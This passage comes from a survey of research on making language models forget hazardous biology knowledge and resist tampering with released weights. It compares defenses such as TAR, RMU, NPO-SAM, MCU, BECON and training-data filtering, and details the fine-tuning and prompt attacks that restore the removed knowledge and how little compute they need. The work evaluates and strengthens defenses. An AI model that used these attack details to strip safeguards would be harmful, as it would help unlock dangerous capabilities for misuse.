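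The choice of attacks also affects the average. Qi and colleagues point out that LoRA, which defeats TAR, accounted for only two of the 28 attacks in the first version of the biology tests, while 20 were variants of one attack. Adding ten more variants of an attack that fails would improve the average without making the model safer.

The published version of the paper by Tamirisa and colleagues gives the score for every attack. Of the 26 biology attacks, 18 left the model's score at 30 percent or below. Four restored it to 60 percent or more, and the best reached 68 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for the undefended model. The average of 35.2 percent falls between these two groups and is typical of neither. Each score is an average over three seeds, so the best single runs may have scored higher.

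Qi and colleagues compare a good security claim to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim that a model resists fine-tuning would similarly have to specify the kinds of fine-tuning, the settings and the number of steps it covers, and testers would then have to search that whole range for an attack that works.

Released weights are harder to protect than a safe. A safe that resists burglars for fifteen minutes is useful because a guard or the police may arrive in that time, but nobody will interrupt someone who is fine-tuning a model on their own computer. A failed burglary may also jam the safe and alert the owner. After a failed fine-tuning run, the attacker can go back to the original file and has lost only some computing time.

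For future tests, Qi and colleagues ask developers to report the worst result over several seeds, use well-tested attack software, and check a broad range of ordinary abilities. They suggest changing the prompt format and fine-tuning the model on unrelated text to see whether the knowledge comes back before claiming that the model has unlearned it. They also want attacks designed specifically for each defense. Researchers who study how to fool image classifiers learned this over about a decade, as slightly adapted attacks repeatedly broke defenses published at leading conferences.

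### Eight methods and eleven attacks

Qi and colleagues had studied two defenses closely. A broader comparison followed in February 2025 from a group that included researchers at the University of Maryland, MIT and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. One member, Domenic Rosati, was the lead developer of RepNoise, one of the defenses tested, so the group was not wholly independent.

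Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to make Llama 3 unlearn hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and added the corrected public TAR model, for a total of 65 models. They ran 11 attacks on every model. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model by altering its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

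To compare the methods before any attack, they combined forgetting and usefulness in one score:

$$S = \frac{\big[W(M) - W(M')\big] - \big[U(M) - U(M')\big]}{W(M) - 0.25}$$

M is the original model and M′ the unlearned one. W is the WMDP biology score as a fraction, and U is a weighted average of three tests of general ability, with half the weight on a test of written conversation. The denominator is how far the original model's biology score is above guessing, so S is 1 if unlearning lowers that score to the level of guessing and leaves U unchanged. For TAR, W fell by 0.42 and U by 0.38, which gives S = 0.04/0.45, or about 0.09.

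The table shows six of the eight methods. Representation rerouting (RR) pushes a model's activations on hazardous text away from their original direction. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains the model to write like someone who does not know the subject.

| | Biology score before attack (percent) | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Unlearning score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
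| Undefended Llama 3 | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |

The best of five prompt attacks on RR gained two points, while tampering gained 40. A tester who tried only prompts would have judged RR close to ideal. A high unlearning score therefore predicts little about what happens once someone has the weights. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 had not included tampering, even though Meta was about to publish the weights of both.

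Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning could undo the leading methods within 16 steps, but four of the nine fine-tuning attacks they list ran for 25 or 50 steps. In their most striking result, a single training step on 64 passages of harmless biology from the retain set raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That is over 300 more correct answers, or about five for each passage, so the gain is very unlikely to come from new learning.

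TAR was the exception, since no attack brought it above 36 percent. This fits the results of Qi and colleagues, whose successful attack used its first 100 steps for warmup alone, twice the length of the longest attack in this comparison. TAR appears to block brief attacks. But the TAR model in the table could barely write, which left it of little use to attackers or anyone else. It scored 0.12 out of 1 for written conversation, compared with 0.78 for the undefended model, and Che and colleagues consider its resistance unremarkable for that reason.

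### What tampering predicts about other attacks

Che and colleagues also tested whether a developer could use tampering to anticipate the risk from prompts that nobody had thought of yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack, LoRA and full fine-tuning, recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that the researchers outside the institute had not seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

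So a developer who fine-tunes a model and recovers nothing has fairly good reason to expect that prompts will not recover much either. But all the models came from Llama 3, and many were successive versions from one training run, so they are far from 65 independent cases. And when Che and colleagues replaced WMDP with the institute's own biology questions and adjusted for each model's WMDP score, most tampering results predicted little about how a model would do.

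The 11 attacks also overlapped a good deal. In a statistical analysis, three underlying factors accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how much each attack recovered from each model. Attacks that work in similar ways tended to succeed on the same models. Attacks that fine-tuned a model on biology text were less alike, and their results against the same model could differ considerably. A tester with limited time would probably learn more from a few quite different attacks, including several kinds of fine-tuning, than from 20 versions of one.

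### The developers' reply

Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, accepted most of the criticism. In the version they published in 2025, they describe the contaminated data and the seed problem, and credit Qi and colleagues with finding that the results at 1,000 steps depend on the order of the text. They reran one long attack with the text in five different orders. The attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in every run and then began to vary, so they now claim resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands. They stress that hundreds of steps is still far more than in the attacks simulated during TAR's training.

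The narrower claim is still too strong as worded. According to the abstract, attackers "cannot remove the safeguards even after hundreds of steps". But the paper's own attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default, include the four that restored the biology score to at least 60 percent. The results support only the claim that TAR withstands many common fine-tuning attacks of that length and fails against some others.

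The developers also argue that a defense is useful if it makes attacks require more work, even when it cannot stop them. Qi and colleagues agree that TAR and RepNoise may do this in some cases. TAR took a longer and more careful attack to undo, while most of the other methods were undone by one training step. The extra work is still small, at well under an hour on four processors, and it falls mainly on the first attacker. Later attackers can copy the published settings, or download the unlocked weights if someone has shared them.

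Qi and colleagues see a better case for defenses against accidents, where someone fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose and unintentionally removes a safeguard. TAR has a mixed record even against accidents. Its biology safeguard survived fine-tuning on economics texts at a low learning rate, but a thousand steps of fine-tuning on ordinary biology texts, with a standard warmup, largely removed it.

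## Why unlearned knowledge returns, and the defenses built on the explanations, 2025 to 2026

By early 2025, many tests had shown that light fine-tuning brings unlearned knowledge back, often even when the fine-tuning text does not contain that knowledge. To explain this, some researchers then measured how far unlearning moves the weights, while others studied the shape of the loss around an unlearned model or how its activations change. Most of these groups also built a defense on their explanation, and some of the defenses resist short attacks much better than earlier methods. But the explanations are hard to reconcile, and two of the defenses change the same property of the model in opposite directions.

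### Forgotten airplanes

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) compares unlearned models with models retrained without the forget set. Retraining a large language model this way is too expensive, so the paper uses image classifiers small enough to retrain.

The main classifier has about 11 million weights and sorts small pictures into ten classes. It learned from 50,000 pictures, including 5,000 airplanes, and the task was to make it forget 500 of the airplanes, chosen because they were unusual. A classifier recognizes a typical airplane whether or not it trained on that picture, so forgetting typical pictures would have no measurable effect. A classifier retrained without the 500 unusual airplanes labeled slightly under half of them correctly.

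Several unlearning methods lowered the original classifier's accuracy to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned classifiers on the retain set alone, which contained none of the 500 pictures, and accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose to nearly 100 percent. The retrained classifier stayed at about 50 percent after the same fine-tuning. The retained pictures alone therefore cannot explain the recovery, and traces of the 500 pictures must have survived in the unlearned classifiers' weights.

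TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, added no resistance in these classifiers. A standard privacy test, which is meant to distinguish pictures the classifier trained on from new ones, also gave no sign that fine-tuning could reverse the unlearning. On SCRUB, one of the most easily reversed methods, the test was right 51.6 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

### Distance from the original weights

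The methods that failed had barely moved the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the movement as the ordinary straight-line distance between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θ_u, treating each set of weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. They also tested the models that lie on the line between the two points:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_u$$

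As α goes from 0 to 1, the original model turns into the unlearned one. If accuracy stays high all the way, the two models are linearly connected, which suggests they lie in the same valley of the loss surface. If accuracy collapses partway, a barrier separates them. There was a barrier between the retrained classifier and the original, but none between the original and the classifier unlearned with SCRUB, so fine-tuning could apparently return the SCRUB classifier to the original's behavior without crossing one.

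Both measures helped predict which methods would resist relearning, but distance was more reliable. One method that Siddiqui and colleagues tried deliberately builds a barrier but leaves the weights fairly close to the original. On the airplanes, it resisted relearning less well than their methods that moved the weights further.

Their simplest defense, Weight Distortion, adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the damage by fine-tuning on the retain set. Another, Weight Dist Reg, trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. After a single pass of repair, the Weight Distortion classifier recognized 43.5 percent of the forgotten airplanes. The retain-set attack raised this to 61.1 percent, which is far below 100 but still above the retrained classifier's level. The defense also lowered accuracy on new pictures to 84.5 percent, compared with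 about 94 percent for a classifier that had barely begun to forget. Across all the methods, the most resistant had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

The evidence for these defenses comes from their developers, who ran each experiment once. The attacks on TAR showed that results can vary widely between runs, although the gaps here are large. Weight Dist Reg, the most resistant method on the first classifier, failed on a classifier with about twice as many weights when Siddiqui and colleagues reused its settings. They suspect the settings needed adjusting.

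It is also unclear whether the approach would work for language models. The classifier's retain set was 99 percent of its training data, so the developers could restore almost any ability the noise had damaged. In language-model experiments, the retain set is usually a tiny sample of the pretraining text. If enough noise were added to move a language model far from its original weights, it might need long and expensive retraining.

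### Steep and flat parts of the loss surface

In February 2025, *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, by Fan, Jia and colleagues, proposed an explanation based on the loss landscape around the unlearned model. Each point in this landscape is one possible setting of the weights, and its height is the loss on hazardous text. Unlearning moves the model to high ground. If the ground falls away steeply nearby, an attacker needs only a few training steps to bring the model back down.

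Fan and colleagues started from negative preference optimization (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It makes this loss small:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right)\right]$$

π_θ(x) is the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set passage x, π₀(x) is the probability that the original model gave it, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how soon the pressure eases. The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

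$$w = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right)$$

At the start, the two probabilities are equal and w is 1, so NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. As the passage becomes less probable, w shrinks toward zero. Suppose β is 0.05 and unlearning has lowered the probability of every token in a 200-token passage to about 61 percent of its original value. Then w is about 0.013, and the passage has almost stopped affecting the weights.

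Fan and colleagues plotted the loss around an NPO model and found that it changed sharply close to the model. To flatten the terrain, they used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues had published in 2021 as a way to make ordinary models work better on new data. The combination, NPO-SAM, solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

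The inner maximum looks for the small change δ, of length at most ρ, that does the most to undo the forgetting. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the model still forgets after that change. In practice, the program estimates the worst δ by taking one step of length ρ along the gradient of the forget loss. It computes a second gradient at that point and applies it to the original weights. To a first approximation, this is the same as minimizing

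$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\|$$

so SAM favors places where the forget loss has a small gradient.

TAR also simulates an attacker, but for 64 steps, while SAM takes one tiny step. Fan and colleagues set the length of that step, ρ, to 0.01. One early step of Adam, a common optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.00001 can move a seven-billion-weight model by about 0.8, more than 80 times as far. SAM therefore simulates only the beginning of an attack, and it helps against a real one only if the flat region extends well beyond the distance used in training.

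To test this, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on a few examples from the biology forget set. They report unlearning effectiveness (one minus accuracy), which the table converts back to accuracy.

| Biology score on WMDP, in percent | NPO | NPO-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 26 | 26 |
| One pass through 20 examples | 43 | 30 |
| One pass through 40 examples | 61 | 50 |
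| One pass through 60 examples | 63 | 55 |
| Three passes through 20 examples | 63 | 41 |

Zephyr-7B scores about 64 percent before unlearning, so 60 examples restored almost all of the lost accuracy after NPO and about three-quarters of it after NPO-SAM. SAM slows relearning, but 60 examples is still a very small attack. These scores are averages over five random draws of examples, so the worst case may be higher. SAM helped RMU less. After 60 examples, RMU scored 64 percent without SAM and 60 percent with it.

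The results for news articles were weaker. After unlearning, neither the NPO model nor the NPO-SAM model reproduced any of the articles word for word. After relearning, they scored 56.6 and 51.5 on a measure of word-for-word recall, compared with 58.3 for the original model. General ability also fell. In the biology experiments, the NPO model scored 44 percent on MMLU and the NPO-SAM model 42 percent, compared with about 58 percent normally for Zephyr-7B. The NPO-SAM model therefore lost about half its margin over guessing.

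Other researchers have since tested SAM. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined it with several unlearning methods. It helped in some cases but not others, and often reduced general ability further. Another team later attacked NPO-SAM alongside other defenses.

### When forgetting is permanent

Moving far from the original model, as Siddiqui and colleagues recommend, can destroy the model along with the knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in language models by asking, for each case of unlearning, whether relearning could reverse it and whether it damaged knowledge the model should have kept. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible and does no such damage.

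Xu and colleagues looked for signs of reversibility in the activations using principal component analysis. This technique takes a layer's activations on many texts and finds the direction in which they vary most, the first principal component. The second component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first. Xu and colleagues measured how far unlearning shifts the average activations in the plane of the original model's first two components, and averaged this shift over all layers.

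In one experiment, researchers gave Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights, 100 successive requests to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. They carried out the requests with gradient ascent at several learning rates, then fine-tuned the model once on everything it was supposed to have forgotten.

| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | Original | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
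| Learning rate 0.000005: forget-set accuracy (percent) | 78.9 | 9.1 | 80.0 |
| Retain-set accuracy (percent) | 65.5 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Shift in activations | 0 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| Learning rate 0.00003: forget-set accuracy (percent) | 78.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Retain-set accuracy (percent) | 65.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Shift in activations | 0 | 133.2 | 104.6 |

Both models appeared to have collapsed after unlearning. Relearning fully restored the one trained at the lower learning rate but barely improved the other. Their accuracy scores gave little indication of this difference, but the second model's activations had shifted more than ten times as far. Special prompts, worked examples in the prompt and storing the weights at lower precision all failed to restore collapsed models that fine-tuning could restore. A tester who relied on those methods would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

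Relearning on data from the forget set restored performance fastest, and a tenth of that set was enough in the main experiments. Data from the retain set or from unrelated subjects restored it more slowly.

Xu and colleagues found one case that came close to the ideal, using WAGLE, a method that changes only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. It lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9 to 27.8 percent, and fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5 percent. In another run, fine-tuning on retain-set data raised it from 37.8 to 46.9 percent. They call this forgetting only "seemingly" irreversible, and the attacks were weak, since none of the reported runs used forget-set data or more relearning data than there had been data to forget. The first run also lowered retain-set accuracy by 14 points.

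Still, an attacker without the forget set is in a similar position to someone who receives declassified weights but not the secret documents. That person could fine-tune on far more unclassified text than Xu and colleagues used, so the result is a reason to run that larger test and can't replace it.

### Dominant and minor components

Xiao and colleagues propose that how easily relearning reverses unlearning depends on the direction in which unlearning changes the model's activations. They examined the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text and found that the first few principal components account for most of the variation. They call these components dominant and the many others minor. Unlearning by gradient ascent mainly changed the activations along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of that change. It reversed much less of the change along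 the minor components.

They suggest that dominant components carry patterns common to many texts, such as topic and grammar, while minor ones carry details of particular texts. An attacker's text shares the common patterns, so training on it restores them quickly. A simplified model of training gives the share of the change along component k that relearning reverses:

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

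where σ_k² is how much the activations vary along that component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose an attack reverses 95 percent of the change along a dominant component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variation, the same attack would reverse only about 3 percent. The formula assumes that the model responds to small weight changes in a nearly linear way and that the attacker's text varies along the same dominant components as the forget set.

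Xiao and colleagues' defense based on this idea, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), modifies existing methods that scramble activations. Before computing the unlearning loss, MCU removes the average activation and the top few components, so the loss acts mainly on the minor ones. They applied MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which trains parts of each layer to stop producing outputs that resemble the original ones. They also combined MCU with CIR, a 2025 technique from Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang that removes dominant components from the gradients.

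Xiao and colleagues tested the models with retraining on T, an attack in which the tester fine-tunes a model on some of the unlearned facts and checks whether other, independent facts return.

| Percent correct on the held-out facts | Biology | Cybersecurity | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 64.0 | 57.6 | 68.4 |
| RMU, after attack | 49.8 | 54.6 | 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU, after attack | 48.7 | 53.9 | 54.9 |
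| MLP Breaking, after attack | 58.8 | 55.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU, after attack | 57.5 | 52.0 | 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR, after attack | 29.7 | 37.2 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU, after attack | 26.4 | 31.6 | 30.9 |

The last row is impressive, with a biology score close to guessing and a loss of less than a point on MMLU. Most of the protection comes from CIR, however. MCU lowered the biology score by little more than a point when used without CIR. Adding it to CIR brought a further gain of 3.3 points on biology, or about five questions at most on a test of this size. The gains on cybersecurity and dates were larger.

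Another experiment supports the explanation more directly. Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of components as before but chose them from the middle of the ranking or at random. After the attack, the cybersecurity score was about 37 percent in both cases, compared with 31.6 percent when they removed the dominant components, so the choice of components mattered, not just the number. The method can also be sensitive to how many components are removed. With only two removed, the biology score after the attack was 36.7 percent, worse than without MCU.

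Retraining on T may be the wrong test for MCU. Deeb and Roger, who devised the attack, warned that it would miss facts that a method hides separately. MCU may hide facts this way, because it aims its changes at components that, according to its developers, carry the details of individual texts. The low scores could therefore mean that the facts were removed or that they were hidden separately. Attacks that train on large amounts of related text, or that alter activations directly, would help distinguish the two.

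### Plateaus and lopsided valleys

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, presented BECON, a defense that tries to make harmful fine-tuning slow. It builds on a standard result about the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature of the loss surface to the smallest. A surface with a high condition number is like a long valley with steep sides and a nearly level floor. Steps large enough to make progress along the floor would overshoot the sides, so training has to take small steps. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, the distance to the best weights θ* after t steps satisfies

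$$\|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t} \|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2$$

where θ₀ is now the attacker's starting point. When κ is 10, this limit falls to about 0.003 percent of its starting value in 100 steps. When κ is 10,000, it is still at 99 percent.

Amber Zheng and colleagues had used this idea in 2025 to protect small models. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the formula gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance, so a high κ allows training to be slow but does not guarantee it. If the loss is steep at the released weights, an attacker can still make rapid progress. Nguyen and colleagues derive lower limits showing that a defense also needs small gradients, which means the model should sit on a plateau.

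BECON therefore adds two kinds of term to the training loss. A plateau term measures how much one small attack step would lower the loss on harmful text, and training shrinks that drop. The other terms raise the condition number. Calculating the exact curvature of a large model would take too much compute, so BECON splits each batch of harmful text into groups and computes a gradient for each. It uses the longest and shortest gradients as stand-ins for the largest and smallest curvature, and trains the model to widen the gap between them.

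Nguyen and colleagues added BECON to NPO, then attacked the unlearned model by fine-tuning it on 60 forget-set examples. It then answered 36 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 63 percent for plain NPO (unlearning effectiveness of 0.64 and 0.37). Fan and colleagues reported 55 percent for NPO-SAM after an attack of the same size. BECON looks clearly better, but the two sets of experiments may differ in their details, and the main biology comparison includes only plain NPO.

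Nguyen and colleagues ran much longer attacks in a separate experiment on harmful requests. They took versions of Llama 2 protected with BECON, RepNoise or TAR, fine-tuned them on harmful instructions, and used a classifier to flag harmful answers. After five passes through the data, it flagged 1 percent of BECON's answers, compared with 13 percent for RepNoise and 43 percent for TAR. BECON's figure rose to 27 percent after 20 passes and 50 percent after 50, and RepNoise did better than BECON in some medium-length attacks. After 100 passes, all three were between 52 and 56 percent. Raising the learning rate had a similar effect to adding passes.

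Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". The 60-example biology test probably covers only the early part of an attack, when BECON works best. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, whereas attackers usually use an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the update for each weight and can take sizable steps even where gradients are small. All of these scores come from BECON's developers, although their long attacks tested it harder than Fan and colleagues tested NPO-SAM.

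### Where the explanations conflict

These researchers agree that common unlearning methods leave most of the original model intact, but they disagree about what to change. SAM is designed to reduce the curvature of the loss on hazardous text, while BECON is designed to increase it in some directions. These opposite changes cannot both be the main source of resistance. BECON's plateau term is, to a first approximation, the same gradient penalty that SAM applies. Nguyen and colleagues tested BECON's terms separately on a model fine-tuned with some harmful data. The plateau term alone lowered the share of harmful answers from 24 to 10 percent, the condition-number terms alone lowered it to 20 percent, and the full method lowered it to 4 percent. Small gradients may therefore explain more of both defenses' success than curvature does.

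Distance and curvature may also be related. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly blends a model's weights with random ones, much as Weight Distortion adds noise. The stated purpose is to raise the condition number, which tends to be high in an untrained network and to fall during training. If so, moving the weights far away could help because it returns the model to a state in which it learns slowly.

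But weight distance alone cannot be the cause. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing the model's behavior. A large distance therefore doesn't prove that knowledge is gone, though a small one is a useful warning sign.

The two studies of activations are harder to reconcile. Xu and colleagues treat a large shift along the original model's first two principal components as a sign of permanent forgetting. Xiao and colleagues find that changes along those components are the easiest to reverse, and MCU is designed to avoid them. An MCU model might therefore show only a small shift on Xu and colleagues' measure, which would suggest that the forgotten knowledge is easy to recover, while Xiao and colleagues predict that it is hard to recover. The disagreement could arise because Xu and colleagues' irreversible cases may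 have involved damage too widespread for brief fine-tuning to repair. Applying their measure and relearning attacks to MCU models would test this.

Most of these theories predict how fast knowledge returns, not whether it is gone. Xiao and colleagues derive a formula in which a component with a thousandth of the dominant component's variation takes a thousand times as many steps to recover, so if the dominant component takes 10 steps, the smaller one takes 10,000. Those 10,000 steps would take less than seven hours on four processors at the speed of the attack that Qi and colleagues ran on TAR. Xiao and colleagues also make the stronger argument that the details carried by minor components differ so much from text to text that training on related material can never reliably restore them. If that holds for real models, it would protect against even patient attackers, but only those who rely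 on fine-tuning with related text.

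## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the weights during training, 2025 to 2026

Data filtering removes hazardous documents from the training data before training begins, whereas every defense described so far starts with a model that has already learned the material. Developers hope filtering will also make models tamper-resistant, since an attacker can't uncover knowledge that a model never had. Testers can use filtered models to see how a model that really lacks the knowledge behaves under attack.

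### Two filters and three models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained three main language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on unfiltered text and the other two on text that excluded documents on subjects such as modifying dangerous viruses.

Their first filter searched the training data for technical terms that a language model had picked out from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. About 92 percent of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. The second filter was a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled documents to recognize hazardous biology. It read only the documents the first filter had flagged, so filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

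All three models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more with a larger share of scientific and instructional material. The strong filter used only the keyword list and dropped every flagged document, 8.42 percent in the first stage and 9.36 percent in the second. The weak filter was identical in the first stage. In the second, it kept flagged documents that the classifier classified as harmless, so it dropped only 4.96 percent. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once to reach the same total of 550 billion tokens.

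O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the WMDP biology questions. That score reflects less knowledge than it suggests, because they found that always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent. Recoveries reported elsewhere that reached only 40 to 50 percent may therefore come partly from such shortcuts, but answer length alone can't explain those above 60 percent, like the one from ten examples against RMU.

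They made two stricter versions of the test. One keeps the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing the options together. On this second version, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On the first, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues had tested under the name representation rerouting. Filtering caused no apparent loss of general ability outside biology.

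### Ten thousand steps of attack

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the WMDP forget set for two passes, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two of the four runs changed every weight, and two used LoRA. The filtered models resisted this attack much better than the circuit-breaking models, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defenses. The one attack that filtering resisted less well altered the activations directly. That attack raised multiple-choice scores but not scores on the version without visible options, so it may have taught the models to exploit the format.

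This attack was far longer than the ones that broke RMU, RepNoise and TAR, but it still took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands, but they expect high-quality hazardous text to be harder to get than computing time.

The test had gaps. All four runs used the same learning rate, and the published curves show their average, although Qi and colleagues had already shown how much a different schedule or a lucky run can change the outcome. Their results came from defenses that put an obstacle in the attacker's way, and a filtered model has no such obstacle. But an attacker could train on quiz questions instead of papers, as *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) did in a later comparison of defenses. The filter also had an unusual advantage, because its keywords came from the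 papers behind the exam questions and so targeted the exam's material very precisely.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version of Roger's idea to train a model on false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in another, and mixed the results into the second stage of training. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the real material under attack, but the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that biology-like text, even when wrong, helped the models find patterns in the questions.

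### Hazardous text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Answering then takes reading comprehension and some ordinary biology, which filtering is meant to preserve.

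Circuit breaking did stop the model from using material supplied in a prompt, because it scrambles the model's activations whenever text resembles the forget set, wherever that text comes from. A model with both defenses could neither recall the material nor use it when it appeared in a prompt. But when the researchers fine-tuned each model and then supplied the abstract, every defense they tested failed, because fine-tuning undid the scrambling and the abstract supplied the missing facts.

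This is a real weakness for public biology, since an attacker can look up papers, although an attacker who can do that may not need the model much. It is much less of a problem for secrets, because someone who can paste a classified passage into a prompt already has it.

### Leaking and reteaching

The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning. When a filtered model learns hazardous biology from the attacker's own text, the knowledge comes from that text and not from the model. An unlearned model that recovers hazardous facts after training on harmless text must still have had them in its weights. Only the second result shows that a model file still contains secret data, which is the question in secrecy law.

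Many experiments fall between these cases, because the tester fine-tunes an unlearned model on hazardous text. A filtered model of the same design can separate what the text taught from what the training uncovered. Let U(D) be the unlearned model's score after fine-tuning on some text D, and F(D) the filtered model's score after the same fine-tuning. The difference

$$E(D) = U(D) - F(D)$$

is then a rough estimate of what came out of the unlearned model's weights. If D is harmless, F(D) should stay where it started, and the unlearned model's whole recovery counts as leakage. If D is hazardous, both scores rise and only the gap counts. A gap of zero is reassuring, but it applies only to the attack that produced it.

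O'Brien and colleagues made this comparison with harmless text by repeating their attack with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in place of the hazardous papers. The filtered models' scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The articles taught the filtered models nothing useful for the test, so the knowledge that the circuit-breaking models regained must already have been in their weights. Hu and colleagues had used a similar control for invented book titles, and Siddiqui and colleagues for airplane pictures. The control for hazardous biology required a language model trained without that knowledge, and such a model is expensive to make.

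### What a filter leaves behind

A model trained on filtered data may still learn some hazardous knowledge, because hazardous sentences turn up in otherwise harmless documents. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or discard a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In the stricter version of their method, a placeholder replaces each medical token, and the model is not trained to predict the placeholder.

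They measured the effect as the amount of training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest models, this was about a thirtieth of the computation actually used with document filtering, and about one seven-thousandth with token replacement. Both effects grew with model size. The differences were smaller under attack. To reach the unfiltered model's loss, models trained with document filtering needed only about 1.5 times as much medical text as models treated with RMU, and those trained with token replacement needed about 13 times as much.

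Facts can also survive filtering because the remaining data imply them. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes tests on specialized biology models whose developers had filtered out data on dangerous viruses. Fine-tuning easily restored some of the removed knowledge, though it may have done so by teaching it again. In other cases, the knowledge had remained despite the filtering. A filter can guarantee that a fact is absent only if it catches every statement of that fact and the remaining data don't imply it.

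### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

A developer who has already trained on the hazardous text would have to retrain from scratch to use filtering. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for a way to use less compute and still get a model that behaves like a filtered one under attack.

They began by training a small model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model, which they called the oracle, on the English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions on text in both languages. The training loss was the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

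$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

where p_v is the probability the oracle gives to token v and q_v is the probability the copying model gives it. The divergence is zero when the two agree on every token, and it fell almost to zero. Judged by its output, the bilingual model now knew no more Korean than the oracle.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, and the bilingual model relearned it much faster. A third model, which they had trained from random weights to copy the oracle, relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The two copies had the same target and nearly the same behavior, so the difference in relearning speed came from their starting weights. This is the clearest evidence so far that perfect behavior after unlearning does not show that the knowledge is gone. It also means that even an ideal unlearning method would fail if it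 only corrected a model's outputs.

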